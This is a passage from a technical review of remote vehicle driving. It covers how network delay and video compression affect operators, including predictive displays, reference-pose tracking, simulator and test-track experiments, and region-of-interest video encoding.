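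The fourth and fifth rows are a useful check on the scaled delay because their total delays were almost the same. The program completed 11 runs when nearly all the delay was in the video and 9 when a good part of it was in the commands. These similar results are what one would expect if steering depends on the total delay, regardless of where in the loop it arises.

The tracking errors are harder to interpret because Khalil and Kwon measured how far the car strayed from its path only on runs it completed. The program therefore seemed to steer better with 150 ms of video delay plus 75 ms of command delay than with 225 ms of video delay alone, because the worst drives had ended early and were excluded. The program was also a mediocre driver even without added delay, when the car was more than 2.3 m off its path 5% of the time. A better driver would probably tolerate more delay, so the exact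 thresholds are of little use for predicting how much delay people can handle. The sudden drop is a more general finding, because control theory predicts one for any fixed way of steering.

### Showing the operator the present

Several research groups have tried to hide the delay from the operator. A predictive display estimates where the car is now from its last known position, its speed and the commands already on their way to it, and shows the operator that estimate. The simplest version draws an outline of the car on the delayed video.

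*Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Vignati and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that redraws the whole camera image to compensate for delay. The car, at the Politecnico di Milano, sent each image with a depth map, which records the distance to every point in the image. The operator's computer calculated how far the car would travel before the next command reached it, which is 1.6 m at 4 m/s with a delay of 0.4 s. It then redrew the scene as the camera would see it from that far ahead, enlarging near objects more than distant ones.

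Delay also varied unpredictably from command to command (jitter), so the computer assumed a delay long enough to cover 95% of recent commands. The car held any command that arrived sooner until that time had passed, which made the delay slightly longer but nearly constant. If no command arrived within 200 ms of the last one, the car would make an emergency stop.

In one corner of a test track, at 10 km/h over 4G, the remotely driven car strayed from the centre line by an average of about 0.53 m without the display and about 0.4 m with it, compared with 0.2 m when the driver was inside the car. The display therefore removed roughly 40% of the difference between remote and in-car driving, even though sending and processing the depth map added about 30 ms of delay. Only one person drove remotely, for two laps with the display and two without, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

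Many predictive displays rely on the Smith predictor, which industrial control engineers have used since the 1950s. The operator's computer runs a model of the car that responds to the steering wheel at once. The display shows the car at the model's current position, minus the model's position one delay ago, plus the latest position received from the real car. If the model is perfect, the two older positions cancel out and the operator seems to be driving without delay. The car still carries out each command late, but the operator no longer reacts to old errors.

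The predictor's vehicle model does not account for a slippery road or a gust that pushes the car sideways, so the operator finds out only when the delayed data arrive. *SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) notes that some predictors extrapolate from the car's recent motion instead of using a vehicle model, but these need time to settle, which delays the prediction.

### Moving the steering into the car

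The Milan group's alternative is successive reference-pose tracking, in which the station sends the car target poses (positions and headings) instead of steering angles. The operator still turns a steering wheel, and about 30 times a second the station converts the wheel's position into a pose a short distance ahead of the car. An onboard controller then works out the steering and speed needed to reach that pose within the limits of the car's tyres and steering motor, and slows the car when the motor cannot turn the wheels fast enough. Because each pose refers to a fixed spot on the road, it remains correct if it arrives a little late.

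Prakash, Vignati and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle Teleoperation*, compared this method with the Smith predictor in a simulator. They analysed data from 17 of the 18 volunteers, who drove at about 22 km/h with a total delay of about 260 ms. The table shows how much each method reduced the car's sideways deviation compared with uncompensated delay.

| Section of track | No delay | Smith predictor | Reference poses |
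|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, 15 m radius | 40% | 54% | 59% |
| Corner, 8 m radius | 47% | 59% | 62% |
| Double lane change | 61% | 71% | 72% |
| Wet corner | 62% | 50% | 74% |
| Strong crosswind | 56% | 22% | 66% |
| Slalom | 77% | 72% | 84% |

The Smith predictor did well on dry, calm sections and poorly in the crosswind, which its model did not account for. On the first three sections, it also beat driving with no delay. Removing a delay cannot explain that, so something else, such as how each mode displayed the steering guide, probably influenced the results. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap in the crosswind is large.

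The Smith predictor's advantage disappeared on a real car, where it was not significantly better than uncompensated driving in any manoeuvre. In *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation* (Prakash, Belloni and colleagues, 2026), four people remotely drove a small electric car at 10 km/h over public 5G, with an average delay of 206 ms. Reference poses cut the average deviation by up to 66%. All four drivers refused to try 13 km/h with the Smith predictor or without compensation because they considered it unsafe. With reference poses, the car completed a trial at that speed, braking to about 6 km/h in the hardest places.

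Every driver used the three methods in the same order, with reference poses last, so practice may have helped. The team points out that practice did not help the Smith predictor, which came second. This is a reasonable reply, but practice may still have had some effect. Nobody has yet shown that the reference-pose method works on a real car at ordinary road speeds.

Operators can also send a whole path and let the car follow it. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) asked seven experts to drive a one-tenth-scale model car round a 30 m track. The experts used a steering wheel, or marked points on a map to draw a path and then set the speed with keys. The median time was 80 s with the steering wheel, 101 s when they drew the path with a mouse, and 111 s when they drew it with a touchscreen. The median workload score, on a scale of 0 to 100,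 was 53 with the steering wheel and 34 with the mouse.

Nobody hit anything with any of the three control methods, but the track was wide and had no moving obstacles. Wolf and colleagues recommend drawing a path when time is not critical, because the car can follow it to the end and stop if the connection fails. One expert felt that the steering wheel allowed a faster response to unexpected events.

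### Why prediction cannot show a new pedestrian

All these methods calculate where the car will be a fraction of a second later, using its speed and the commands still on their way to it. In simulation this can work almost perfectly. In *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles*, a 2021 paper, a simulated car with a 500 ms delay and a predictive display took the same path between obstacles as it did with no delay, though the obstacles were stationary.

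Other road users are harder to predict. Prakash and colleagues' display moves only the camera's viewpoint, so a cyclist stays where the old picture showed them. With a delay of 0.33 s, a cyclist riding at 5 m/s appears 1.7 m from their true position. A better system could estimate the cyclist's speed and move them too, but it would still be wrong if the cyclist braked or turned.

The station has no data about a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked lorry after the camera took the latest picture the station received. The Milan team says that it can simulate objects leaving the view but not new ones appearing. Its software fills the gaps with colours from neighbouring pixels, so the operator may see an apparently up-to-date view of an empty road when a person is standing on it.

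Video models that generate realistic footage do not remove this limit. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) tested five publicly available models on simulated driving footage, without adapting them to the task. They took 1.3 to 3.9 s to produce each picture, while a live display at 15 pictures a second allows 0.067 s. The fastest model was among the least accurate, and another drifted when vehicles and pedestrians were moving. Faster and better-trained models will probably close much of that gap. They could learn that people often step out from behind lorries, and a display could then warn the operator to slow down, but the models cannot determine whether someone is stepping out now.

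Sending poses or paths does not solve the problem either. In the Milan simulator, obstacles also appeared suddenly when the car was within 10 m. With reference poses, drivers passed them with about as much room as they had with no delay. However, the onboard controller had no information about the obstacles. The drivers saw and steered round them, and the car slowed because the steering was sharp. At 22 km/h, the delay used up about 1.6 m of the 10 m. At 50 km/h it would have used 3.6 m, and the car needs 24 m just to brake.

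When a person suddenly appears ahead, the vehicle travels v·T + v²/(2a) before stopping, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Here v is the vehicle's speed, T is the delay and a is the braking deceleration. Sensors and software on board can avoid the delay by braking before the picture reaches the operator.

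## Driving experiments with added delay

Several research groups have measured how much delay people can handle when they drive remotely. They add delay while volunteers drive a simulator or control a real vehicle from a remote station. Unlike the fixed steering formulas and programs described so far, people can learn to expect the delay, steer more gently and slow down.

In most of these experiments, volunteers drove almost normally at low speed with a loop delay of up to about 0.3 s, and clearly worse with 0.5 to 0.7 s. The delay at which driving got worse depended on the speed, the task and the measure used. Published figures are hard to compare because some cover the whole loop and others only the added delay, sometimes in each direction.

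### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

Researchers often treat 300 ms as the longest delay a trained remote driver can handle, and a US Senate report uses the figure too. Much of the support for it comes from a simulator experiment that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019, which is also part of Neumeier's thesis.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers, with an average age of 27, drove a simulated car on roads without other traffic. They sat in a racing-game seat with a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. After up to 200 seconds of practice without added delay, they did three tasks. In the pylon task, they zigzagged between cones on the centre line of a double bend. In the snake task, they followed a winding road, and in the parking task, they parked between other cars.

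The volunteers did each task at delay settings of 0, 0.15 and 0.3 s. The simulator applied the delay twice, once to the driver's commands and once to the picture, so it added 0, 0.3 or 0.6 s to the loop. The equipment itself took another 67 ms to show the effect of an input on screen, which made the total loop delays 67, 367 and 667 ms.

| Task and measure (medians) | 67 ms | 367 ms | 667 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
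| Pylon: speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Pylon: lane deviation | 1.07 m | 1.27 m | 1.41 m |
| Snake: speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Snake: lane deviation | 0.96 m | 1.07 m | 1.30 m |
| Parking: speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |

Lane deviation, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, was significantly higher with a delay of 667 ms than with 67 ms in both the pylon and the snake task. Lane deviation in the snake task is the better measure of lane keeping because the pylon task requires drivers to weave.

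At a delay of 367 ms, the increase in lane deviation was not statistically significant, but drivers went significantly more slowly round the pylons and turned the wheel further. They also braked harder on the winding road. Their median workload rating rose from 4.5 to 7.5, and reached 13 at 667 ms.

In the parking task, the team found no significant difference even at 667 ms. A car moving at 4 km/h covers about 0.7 m in that time. Drivers on the winding road covered the same distance during the simulator's own 67 ms delay, which would not be expected to cause them difficulty.

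In the thesis, Neumeier considers a round-trip time below 300 ms sufficient for skilled and trained operators. This often-quoted figure refers to the middle setting, which added 150 ms in each direction. It excludes the simulator's own 67 ms, so it corresponds to a loop delay of about 367 ms.

The 0.3 s figure is easy to misread because the longest setting was also 0.3 s, but in each direction. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) describes the three levels as 0, 150 and 300 ms and reports clear degradation at 300 ms, without mentioning that the delay applied both ways. Readers could conclude that driving deteriorates sharply at a total delay of 300 ms, but the drivers at that setting had a loop delay of 667 ms.

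The experiment also gives little reason to prefer 300 ms to a nearby value. The team tested no constant delay between 67 and 367 ms, so driving may have started to get worse earlier. The team judged that training would help the volunteers cope with 300 ms, but it tested them only as first-time remote drivers. Their median confidence that they could drive a car remotely with passengers on board fell from 2 to 0.5 on a five-point scale.

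### Smaller steps and higher speeds

Testing more delays should show more precisely where driving gets worse. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, tested seven delays from 0 to 900 ms. Twenty people in their 20s and 30s drove with each delay five times in a simulator, for a total of 700 runs. They had to change lanes and change back along a course of 30 cones. The team calls this an urban scenario, although there was no traffic. The delay applied to the steering, accelerator and brake commands, in addition to the simulator's own delay.

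The drivers stayed about equally close to the ideal line with delays of up to 300 ms. Compared with no delay, their average error was about 20% higher at 400 ms, 60% higher at 500 ms and nearly four times as high at 900 ms. Lim and colleagues conclude that driving starts to get worse between 300 and 400 ms. However, the increase in error was statistically significant at 500 ms but not at 400 ms, so the decline could have begun anywhere between 300 and 500 ms.

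The number of cones hit is a less useful measure at long delays because some cars left the track and missed the cones. Four people with more than ten years of driving experience made smaller errors than the others at short delays, but were no better than the least experienced group at 900 ms. A group of four is too small to support much broader conclusions.

At higher speeds, drivers had trouble with shorter delays. *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions* (2023) reports a simulator experiment with 72 people and delays of 50, 150 and 250 ms. They followed a car round a bend, reacted when it braked suddenly, and then drove on a motorway in traffic. At 250 ms, they swerved more than at 50 ms, both in the bend and on the motorway, and were worse at keeping a steady speed and distance behind the car in front. Their driving at 150 ms was not significantly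 different from that at 50 ms.

Speed probably explains much of the difference between these results and the 2019 experiment. At 90 km/h, a car covers 6.3 m in 250 ms. On the winding road in Neumeier's study, drivers covered 5.8 m during the longest delay of 667 ms.

Small robots are a less direct comparison, but *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports a similar range. People steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms.

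### Remote driving on real test tracks

In one experiment described in *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), 18 people drove a real vehicle at Arlanda test track in Sweden from a laboratory 36 km away. They followed lane markings round a circular track, drove a slalom, reversed to a simulated loading dock and parked. The system's shortest possible round-trip delay was 155 ms. The researchers added 140 or 340 ms, for totals of 295 and 495 ms, without telling the drivers which delay they had.

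Most drivers noticed a change at 495 ms, but they did not always recognise it as delay. Some thought it was windy at the track, and others felt that the steering had become more sensitive. One noticed no difference. In preliminary results, drivers rated the 495 ms laps as significantly more demanding and their own performance as lower. Jernberg and Andersson concentrate on what drivers felt and noticed, so their results show that the longest delay was unpleasant, but not how much it affected steering or speed.

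They also describe three simulator experiments with 114 people in total and delays between 74 and 289 ms. Participants drove through a town and along country roads with five hazards in each, such as a child running out from behind a bus. In one experiment, 26 people knew exactly how much delay they had and another 26 did not. The two groups drove about equally well, and longer delays made little difference. But in two experiments, drivers felt significantly less in control at the longest delay.

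These results may make delay look less harmful than it is, because the drivers repeated the same course up to four times and learned where the hazards were. One driver said they had braked everywhere they knew a car could appear. An operator who takes over a car on an unfamiliar street doesn't know where to expect hazards.

In Dutch trials of 4G and 5G, den Ouden and colleagues had three remote drivers steer through a slalom on a closed car park at 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h, and compared their paths with those of a driver in the car. The team found no clear link between latency and driving performance, and concluded that the network was good enough for remote driving below 40 km/h.

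The test could hardly have detected an effect of delay, because the delays differed so little. The network accounted for only a small part of the total delay of about 220 ms, so switching from 4G to 5G could change the total by only a few per cent. The team also discarded runs in which the car hit a cone or the video dropped out, which were the runs most likely to show a harmful effect.

Even so, some drivers failed at the higher speeds. One could not complete the slalom at 40 km/h on either network, or at 30 km/h on 4G. Another failed at 40 km/h on 4G but succeeded on 5G. The team could not tell whether the second driver succeeded because of the faster network or because of more practice.

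The remote drivers also turned much later than the delay alone would explain. The driver in the car usually started turning before reaching a cone, while the remote drivers nearly always waited until they had passed it. In the worst case, at 10 km/h, one of them turned 4.3 to 5.7 m later than the driver in the car, or 1.5 to 2 seconds. At that speed, a delay of 220 ms accounts for only 0.6 m. Much of the rest may have come from the view, since it is hard to judge on a screen when the car has cleared a cone. Den Ouden and colleagues also name the limits of the operator's display and controls as a possible cause.

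Before the field test, the team tried the same tasks with a simulated car and network. A delay of 20 ms had little effect when drivers braked for a cone. When 1% of data packets were also lost, drivers could still stop at about the right place, but nobody completed the slalom because too many pictures were missing. The field results exclude runs with missing pictures, so they leave out an effect that was much larger in simulation than that of the added delay.

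### Longer delay with poorer video

When mobile coverage is weak, the delay often gets longer and the video quality gets worse at the same time. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich tested both together in a simulator study published in May 2026. Twenty-five people aged 20 to 38 each made five drives. The route included situations that automated cars can fail to handle, such as roadworks, a broken traffic light, a faulty level crossing and passengers getting off a bus.

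Even without added delay, the simulator took about 413 ms to show the effect of a steering movement. The team calls this glass-to-glass latency, but it matches the loop delay because the measurement starts with the steering input. The best-case drive had this delay and a video bitrate of 9,000 kilobits a second (kbit/s). The other four drives combined an extra 100 or 300 ms of delay with a bitrate of 2,000 or 500 kbit/s, giving loop delays of about 513 or 713 ms.

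Drivers reversed their steering significantly more often with the longer delay, which is consistent with overcorrecting. The increase was small. The team's estimates correspond to a rise from about 0.03 to 0.13 reversals a minute at the lower bitrate. These rates are so low that the software probably counted only large reversals.

The longer delay also lowered the average speed by about 3 km/h at the lower bitrate, but this could have been due to chance. Compared with the best case, drivers were significantly slower at 500 kbit/s, but 300 ms of extra delay made no meaningful difference to speed at 2,000 kbit/s.

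Drivers crashed 2.29 times as often with 300 ms of extra delay as with 100 ms. At 500 kbit/s, the estimates correspond to about 7 crashes in 25 drives with the shorter delay and 16 with the longer one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from about a third fewer crashes at the longer delay to more than seven times as many.

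Trautmannsheimer and colleagues conclude that engineers can treat delay and video quality as largely independent, because neither clearly strengthened the other's effect on driving. But with only 25 people, the study could easily have missed such an interaction. Nobody drove with less than 413 ms of delay, so the study also cannot show how that much delay affects driving.

The team considers heart measurements the most sensitive sign of strain, but the ones it reported contradict each other. The longer delay increased both heart rate and the time between heartbeats, although a faster heartbeat means less time between beats. At least one of these results must be wrong, so neither is good evidence that delay put drivers under stress.

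### The delays on one scale

The table converts the delays to loop delay as far as possible. For three of the experiments, the equipment adds an unknown amount.

| Experiment | Drivers and vehicle | Loop delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumeier | 28, simulator | 67, 367, 667 ms | Slower at 367 ms in one task; worse lane keeping at 667 ms; parking unaffected |
| Lim and colleagues | 20, simulator | 0 to 900 ms, plus equipment | Larger errors from between 300 and 500 ms |
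| *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators’ performance in inter-urban conditions* | 72, simulator | 50, 150, 250 ms, plus any equipment delay | More swerving at 250 ms at higher speeds |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 114, simulators | 74 to 289 ms | Little change in driving; less feeling of control |
| Jernberg and Andersson | 18, real vehicle | 155, 295, 495 ms | Higher workload at 495 ms |
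| den Ouden and colleagues | 3, real cars | About 220 ms | No clear link with latency; some failures at 30 and 40 km/h |
| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | 25, simulator | 413, 513, 713 ms | More steering reversals at 713 ms; crash result uncertain |
| Liu, Kwak and colleagues (2017) | 11, one-tenth-scale car | None added, about 95 ms random, 358 ms constant, plus equipment | Random delay worse than the longer constant delay |

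### Whether a changing delay is worse

An operator's display can smooth out jitter only by making the delay longer. This is worthwhile only if drivers do better with a long, constant delay than with a short, changing one.

In *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, Liu and colleagues compared random and constant delay. They first measured LTE round-trip times of 56 to 358 ms, with an average of 98 ms, on a 22-mile drive around a university campus. Eleven volunteers then drove a one-tenth-scale car around an indoor track using its cameras. They drove five laps without added delay, five with a random delay averaging about 95 ms, and five with a constant delay of 358 ms. The constant delay imitated a display that delays every frame to match the slowest one.

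The constant delay added 38 seconds and 2.7 lane errors to the average lap. The random delay added 78 seconds and 4.5 errors, though it averaged only about a quarter as long. With the random delay, drivers could not tell whether the car had carried out their commands, and some began to drive a short way, stop and wait. With the constant delay, they drove too fast at first but adapted over the five laps. Liu and colleagues concluded that keeping the delay stable matters more than keeping it short. Researchers still cite this result, including Cauchi and colleagues in 2026.

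Neumeier's 2019 experiment did not confirm that varying delay impairs driving more than constant delay. The 28 volunteers also drove a long road on which the added round-trip delay varied between 0 and 0.5 s from one stretch to the next. Their lane deviation there was 1.59 m, higher than on the winding road at any constant delay, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the drives without added delay.

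The comparison is weak evidence for either side because the roads differed and people drove the long one faster, averaging 53 km/h compared with 31 to 38 km/h on the winding one. Drivers' complaints are also inconclusive. After the long road, 17 of the 28 drivers named unpredictable delay as a problem, but 9 said the same after driving with a constant loop delay of 667 ms.

The two experiments also varied the delay differently. Liu and colleagues used a network emulator that changed it at random, while Neumeier's drivers had the same delay for a whole stretch of road and could get used to it. Delay on real networks probably falls in between, because it can build up over many video frames, as it did in Minneapolis. If the emulator delayed each packet independently, it may have made the video more erratic than a real network would, and so overstated the effect of random delay.

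Den Ouden and colleagues think that occasional latency peaks of almost 500 ms are unlikely to affect drivers, because a car responds too slowly for such brief delays to matter. This is plausible for a single late picture, but not for the half-minute episodes in Minneapolis. In simulations by Ji and colleagues, the pattern of delays also mattered at higher speeds.

A delay that varies from frame to frame is probably harder to handle than a constant one of similar length. It is still unclear how much longer a constant delay can be before it becomes harder to handle than a varying one. Liu and colleagues tested only one such trade-off, with a model car moving at walking pace or slower.

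### Slowing down to cope

Drivers often respond to delay by slowing down. In the 2019 experiment, the median speed fell by 26% in the pylon task and 18% on the winding road between the shortest and longest delays. Lim and colleagues' drivers took 6.6 seconds to complete the course with a 300 ms delay, compared with 5.4 seconds without one. In Jernberg and Andersson's simulator experiment with informed and uninformed groups, drivers who knew the delay said they compensated by driving more defensively.

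Slowing down can hide some of the harm from delay, since a slower car is easier to keep in its lane. A fair comparison would report speed and accuracy together, or hold the speed constant. Den Ouden and colleagues asked their drivers to keep a constant speed, and the drivers sometimes could not finish the course.

Drivers who slow down by choice do not fully compensate for the delay. According to Ji and colleagues' model, a driver whose delay doubles has to halve their speed to steer as well as before. On Neumeier's winding road, drivers with a loop delay of 367 ms drove at about 35 km/h. By the model, they had to slow to about 19 km/h to steer as well at 667 ms, but they drove at 31 km/h and kept to their lane less well. The volunteers may have accepted larger errors because nobody could get hurt.

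At very long delays, some drivers stopped trying to compensate. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, drivers slowed down as the delay rose to 300 ms, but at 900 ms they finished the course in 3.4 seconds, faster than with no delay. The researchers think these drivers had lost control and just wanted to reach the end. A remote driving system should therefore automatically limit the vehicle's speed as the delay grows, since operators may not slow down enough.

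In the simulator experiments, drivers who had not been told about the delay adapted as well as those who had, but blamed tiredness, the pedals or their own learning for the difference. Only three of them mentioned a delay. On the test track, drivers who suspected that the delay had changed became frustrated, and some were almost hostile. Jernberg and Andersson recommend showing operators the current delay. This would also help them realise that the car needs more room to stop, which they might miss if they thought they were tired.

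### Why no single safe limit follows

Most of the experiments used small groups of young people. The average age was 27 in both German simulator studies, and the median in the model-car study was 28. Neumeier and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues defend this by arguing that future remote operators will probably be young and used to technology. Even so, volunteers with a few minutes of practice are a poor guide to professionals who drive remotely every day. Training could increase the delay people can handle, while boredom and long shifts could reduce it.

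Crashes are the outcome that matters most, but they are too rare in these experiments to show clearly how delay affects them. A rough calculation from the uncertainty in Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' result suggests that a similar study would need about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 2.29. The experiment with 72 people had 20% more crashes at 250 ms than at 50 ms, and 8% more at 150 ms, but neither difference was statistically significant. By the same calculation, detecting a 20% increase would take more than 2,000 people. These results do not show that a delay of 150 or 250 ms is safe.

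Neumeier, Lim, Liu and den Ouden, each with colleagues, tested steering on courses without other road users. These tests can show how much delay makes a driver start to weave, but not how much makes a driver hit a cyclist who has changed direction.

Jernberg and Andersson report that some researchers consider any delay above 170 ms harmful, while others accept 250 ms, or 300 ms for a skilled operator. Some accept 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed, and most rule out continuous driving above 700 ms. These limits differ partly because they refer to different speeds and tasks.

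A useful limit would have to apply to the whole loop delay and specify the speed, the task and how much the delay may vary. Volunteers could park with a longer delay than the Luxembourg car's 500 ms, but Lim's drivers made significantly larger errors at roughly 500 ms. The Munich Audi's delay of about 240 ms over LTE should be manageable on a quiet street at low speed, but it is almost as long as the delay that made drivers swerve more on the simulated motorway.

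## Detail, depth and motion lost in video

Most of the delay experiments showed drivers clear video. A vehicle on a mobile connection usually has to compress its video heavily, and the operator watches it on flat screens from a stationary chair. Heavy compression can act like extra delay, because people take longer to recognise a hazard in a poor picture.

### Sharing the uplink between cameras

The bitrate limits how many bits the encoder can spend on each pixel, and the average is:

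b = R / (N·w·h·f)

The number of bits available for each pixel is the total bitrate divided by the number of pixels all the cameras send each second. *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times* (Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Georg and colleagues in which six cameras shared either 15 or 5 megabits a second. If each camera sent 30 pictures a second of 960 by 520 pixels, the lower rate would leave about 0.06 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in an uncompressed colour picture.

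When the bitrate falls, the vehicle can switch off cameras, send lower-resolution pictures, or compress each picture more heavily without changing anything else. Distant objects disappear at lower resolution.

Cutting the frame rate from 30 to 10 pictures a second gives each picture three times as many bits at the same bandwidth, but a car doing 50 km/h then moves 1.4 m between pictures instead of 0.5 m. *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* (2017) cites research on video games in which players did up to seven times worse at 4 pictures a second than at 30.

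A lower frame rate can also add delay. Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *SEG-JPEG*, streamed video from a small delivery vehicle over 4G at 500 kbit/s. With the common H.264 format, the median glass-to-glass latency was 195 ms at 30 frames a second and more than 500 ms at 10. The encoder and decoder probably hold back a fixed number of frames, and each frame lasts three times as long at 10 frames a second.

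An encoder can also send less data by searching earlier pictures more thoroughly for matching patches. Neumeier compared search methods for H.265, the successor to H.264, on ten road clips. The most thorough method needed a median of 340 kbit/s but encoded only 7 pictures a second, too slow for live driving. A quicker one needed 352 kbit/s and encoded 33 pictures a second. Switching from H.264 to H.265 saves much more data. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Dror and Hadar, 2024) cites a comparison for live video in which H.265 needed 42% less data than H.264 for the same measured quality.

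Cameras also do not need equal shares of the bandwidth. Neumeier mentions a system by Hofbauer and colleagues that ranks the cameras and compresses video from the less important ones more strongly. *TAMS* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot arm with three cameras. Its software infers which phase of the task the arm is in, gives the most useful camera the most data and keeps a basic picture from the other two.

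Software that varies how much data each camera view gets probably suits a robot arm better than a car. The arm repeats a known sequence on a table, whereas a cyclist can approach a car from the side that the software has just given the least data.

### What disappears first

Small and distant objects cover few pixels in a video picture, so they have little detail to lose. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) describes a car-sized test vehicle whose cameras each cover about 84° and produce pictures 960 pixels wide. Near the middle of such a picture, an object's width in pixels is about 533 times its real width divided by its distance. The table gives approximate pixel widths for four objects.

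| Object | At 10 m | At 25 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 96 pixels | 38 pixels | 19 pixels |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 27 pixels | 11 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Football, 0.22 m wide | 12 pixels | 5 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Traffic light lamp, 0.2 m wide | 11 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |

A remotely driven car at 50 km/h needs about 45 m to stop if the loop delay is 0.5 s and the operator reacts in one second. At that distance, a pedestrian is 6 pixels wide in the video and a lamp is 2 pixels wide, even before compression.

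The encoder then divides the picture into blocks and encodes each with a limited number of bits. In H.265, the smallest block is 8 by 8 pixels, so the pedestrian is narrower than a single block. Coarse compression keeps a block's average brightness but drops its fine variations, and the pedestrian fades into the background. Colour detail is lost sooner than brightness detail because the usual settings store one colour value for every four pixels. A red lamp two pixels wide may therefore have a single colour value. Sign lettering, thin poles, hand signals and people in dark clothes against a dark background are also likely to be lost early.

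Compressed video can also show things that are no longer there. When the data rate is too low, H.264 can leave remnants of a moving pedestrian from an earlier picture on the screen. Donnelly and colleagues found this ghosting at 500 kbit/s, and when the vehicle was moving, the H.264 video broke up so badly that they considered it unusable. Because each picture builds on the one before, missing data damages the video until the encoder next sends a complete picture.

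### Slower reactions to a poorer picture

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much video compression slows reactions. They recorded 20 road clips in which a ball rolled into the road from behind an obstruction. They chose a ball because it is small and a child might run after it. Thirty-four people with an average age of 25 watched the clips with one foot on the brake pedal and pressed it when they saw a reason to stop. They also watched some clips without a ball, so that they would not simply expect one.

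Each clip came in five quality settings, from Q20 (finest) to Q50 (coarsest). People saw each clip once, at a random setting. The last column shows how much further than at Q20 a car doing 50 km/h would travel before the operator braked.

| Setting | Average reaction time | Extra distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Q20 | 578 ms | – |
| Q28 | 574 ms | None |
| Q36 | 607 ms | 0.4 m |
| Q44 | 729 ms | 2.1 m |
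| Q50 | 939 ms | 5.0 m |

Q20 and Q28 gave nearly identical video because both reached the software's limit of about 2 Mbit/s. At Q36, people rated the picture significantly worse, thought it affected their performance more, and considered it less adequate for remote driving. Their reactions did not slow significantly until Q44. At Q50 they reacted 361 ms slower than at Q20, a difference longer than the entire loop delay of the Munich Audi over LTE.

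Operators therefore seem to notice a poor picture before it slows them down, so their complaints could serve as an early warning. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this works only if operators act on their own judgement by slowing down or stopping.

Compression probably impairs remote drivers more on the road than it did the volunteers in this test, who were not steering and knew that something might appear. Several said the ball was easy to see even in poor video because it moved, and that an object lying still might be harder to spot. One person missed a ball at Q50, and the team left that trial out of the average. The compression settings apply only to pictures of this size.

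These figures allow a rough comparison with the delay that compression avoids. On the Minneapolis drives, lightly compressed video could fall seconds behind when the network slowed, and compressing to Q36 would then save far more time than the 29 ms it adds to the operator's reaction time. Compressing to Q50 to shorten an ordinary network delay of less than 100 ms would slow the operator's response overall. A system that adjusts the bitrate automatically needs a minimum, below which the vehicle should slow down or stop instead of compressing the video further.

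### How little data people will accept

Neumeier looked for the minimum video quality for remote driving by asking people what they would be willing to drive with. The study used ten front-camera clips from Waymo's public dataset, covering motorways, suburbs, country roads and city streets in different weather and light. Neumeier encoded them in 25,920 ways and scored each version with VMAF, a measure Netflix developed to estimate how good a video looks. An online survey included five quality levels per clip. Seventy people with suitable screens each rated ten of these versions and said whether the quality would be enough for them to drive the car remotely.

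For eight of the ten scenes, at least one version reached "rather yes". Neumeier then worked out the lowest bitrate at which a real-time encoder could produce that quality. It ranged from 280 kbit/s for a motorway to 832 kbit/s for a suburb, both on rainy days.

No version of the video was good enough for a suburban street on a rainy night or a motorway in rain at dawn or dusk. Even the best versions, at more than 6 Mbit/s, averaged only 1.8 and 1.7 respectively on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). At such bitrates, the limit is more likely to be the camera than the network. A driver in the car would also see less in these conditions, but a better connection would do little to close any remaining gap between that driver's view and the remote operator's.

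Each version had only 10 to 19 ratings, so a few people could change the result. In two city scenes, the highest-quality version scored lower than the second highest. The clips also ran at twice their real speed, because the dataset has 10 frames a second and Neumeier showed 20. The faster playback may have made raters more cautious.

The estimate of 832 kbit/s covers one camera, so a remote driver using six would need about 5 Mbit/s. Georg and colleagues used 5 Mbit/s as the lower of two bitrates in their experiment, and found that picture quality significantly affected people's situation awareness, their estimate of the car's position in its lane and their decisions about whether it was safe to continue. Donnelly and colleagues report that recent remote driving trials using H.264 typically needed at least 20 Mbit/s. In the May 2026 simulator experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues,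 people drove more slowly at 500 kbit/s than at 9,000 kbit/s.

In surveys, viewers can report that a picture looks blurred, but not that they failed to see a pedestrian who had faded into the background.

### Sparing signs, lights and people

In region-of-interest compression, software in the vehicle marks the parts of the picture that matter for driving, and the encoder preserves more detail in them than in the rest.

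Dror and Hadar had earlier divided the picture into important areas and background, and found that this improved signs and traffic lights only slightly. The important areas included the road and other cars, which fill so much of the picture that each part gained little extra data. Their 2024 method has three levels. Sky, trees and buildings get the fewest bits, while roads, markings, cars and pedestrians get more. Traffic signs and lights get the most relative to their size, which adds little data overall because they are small.

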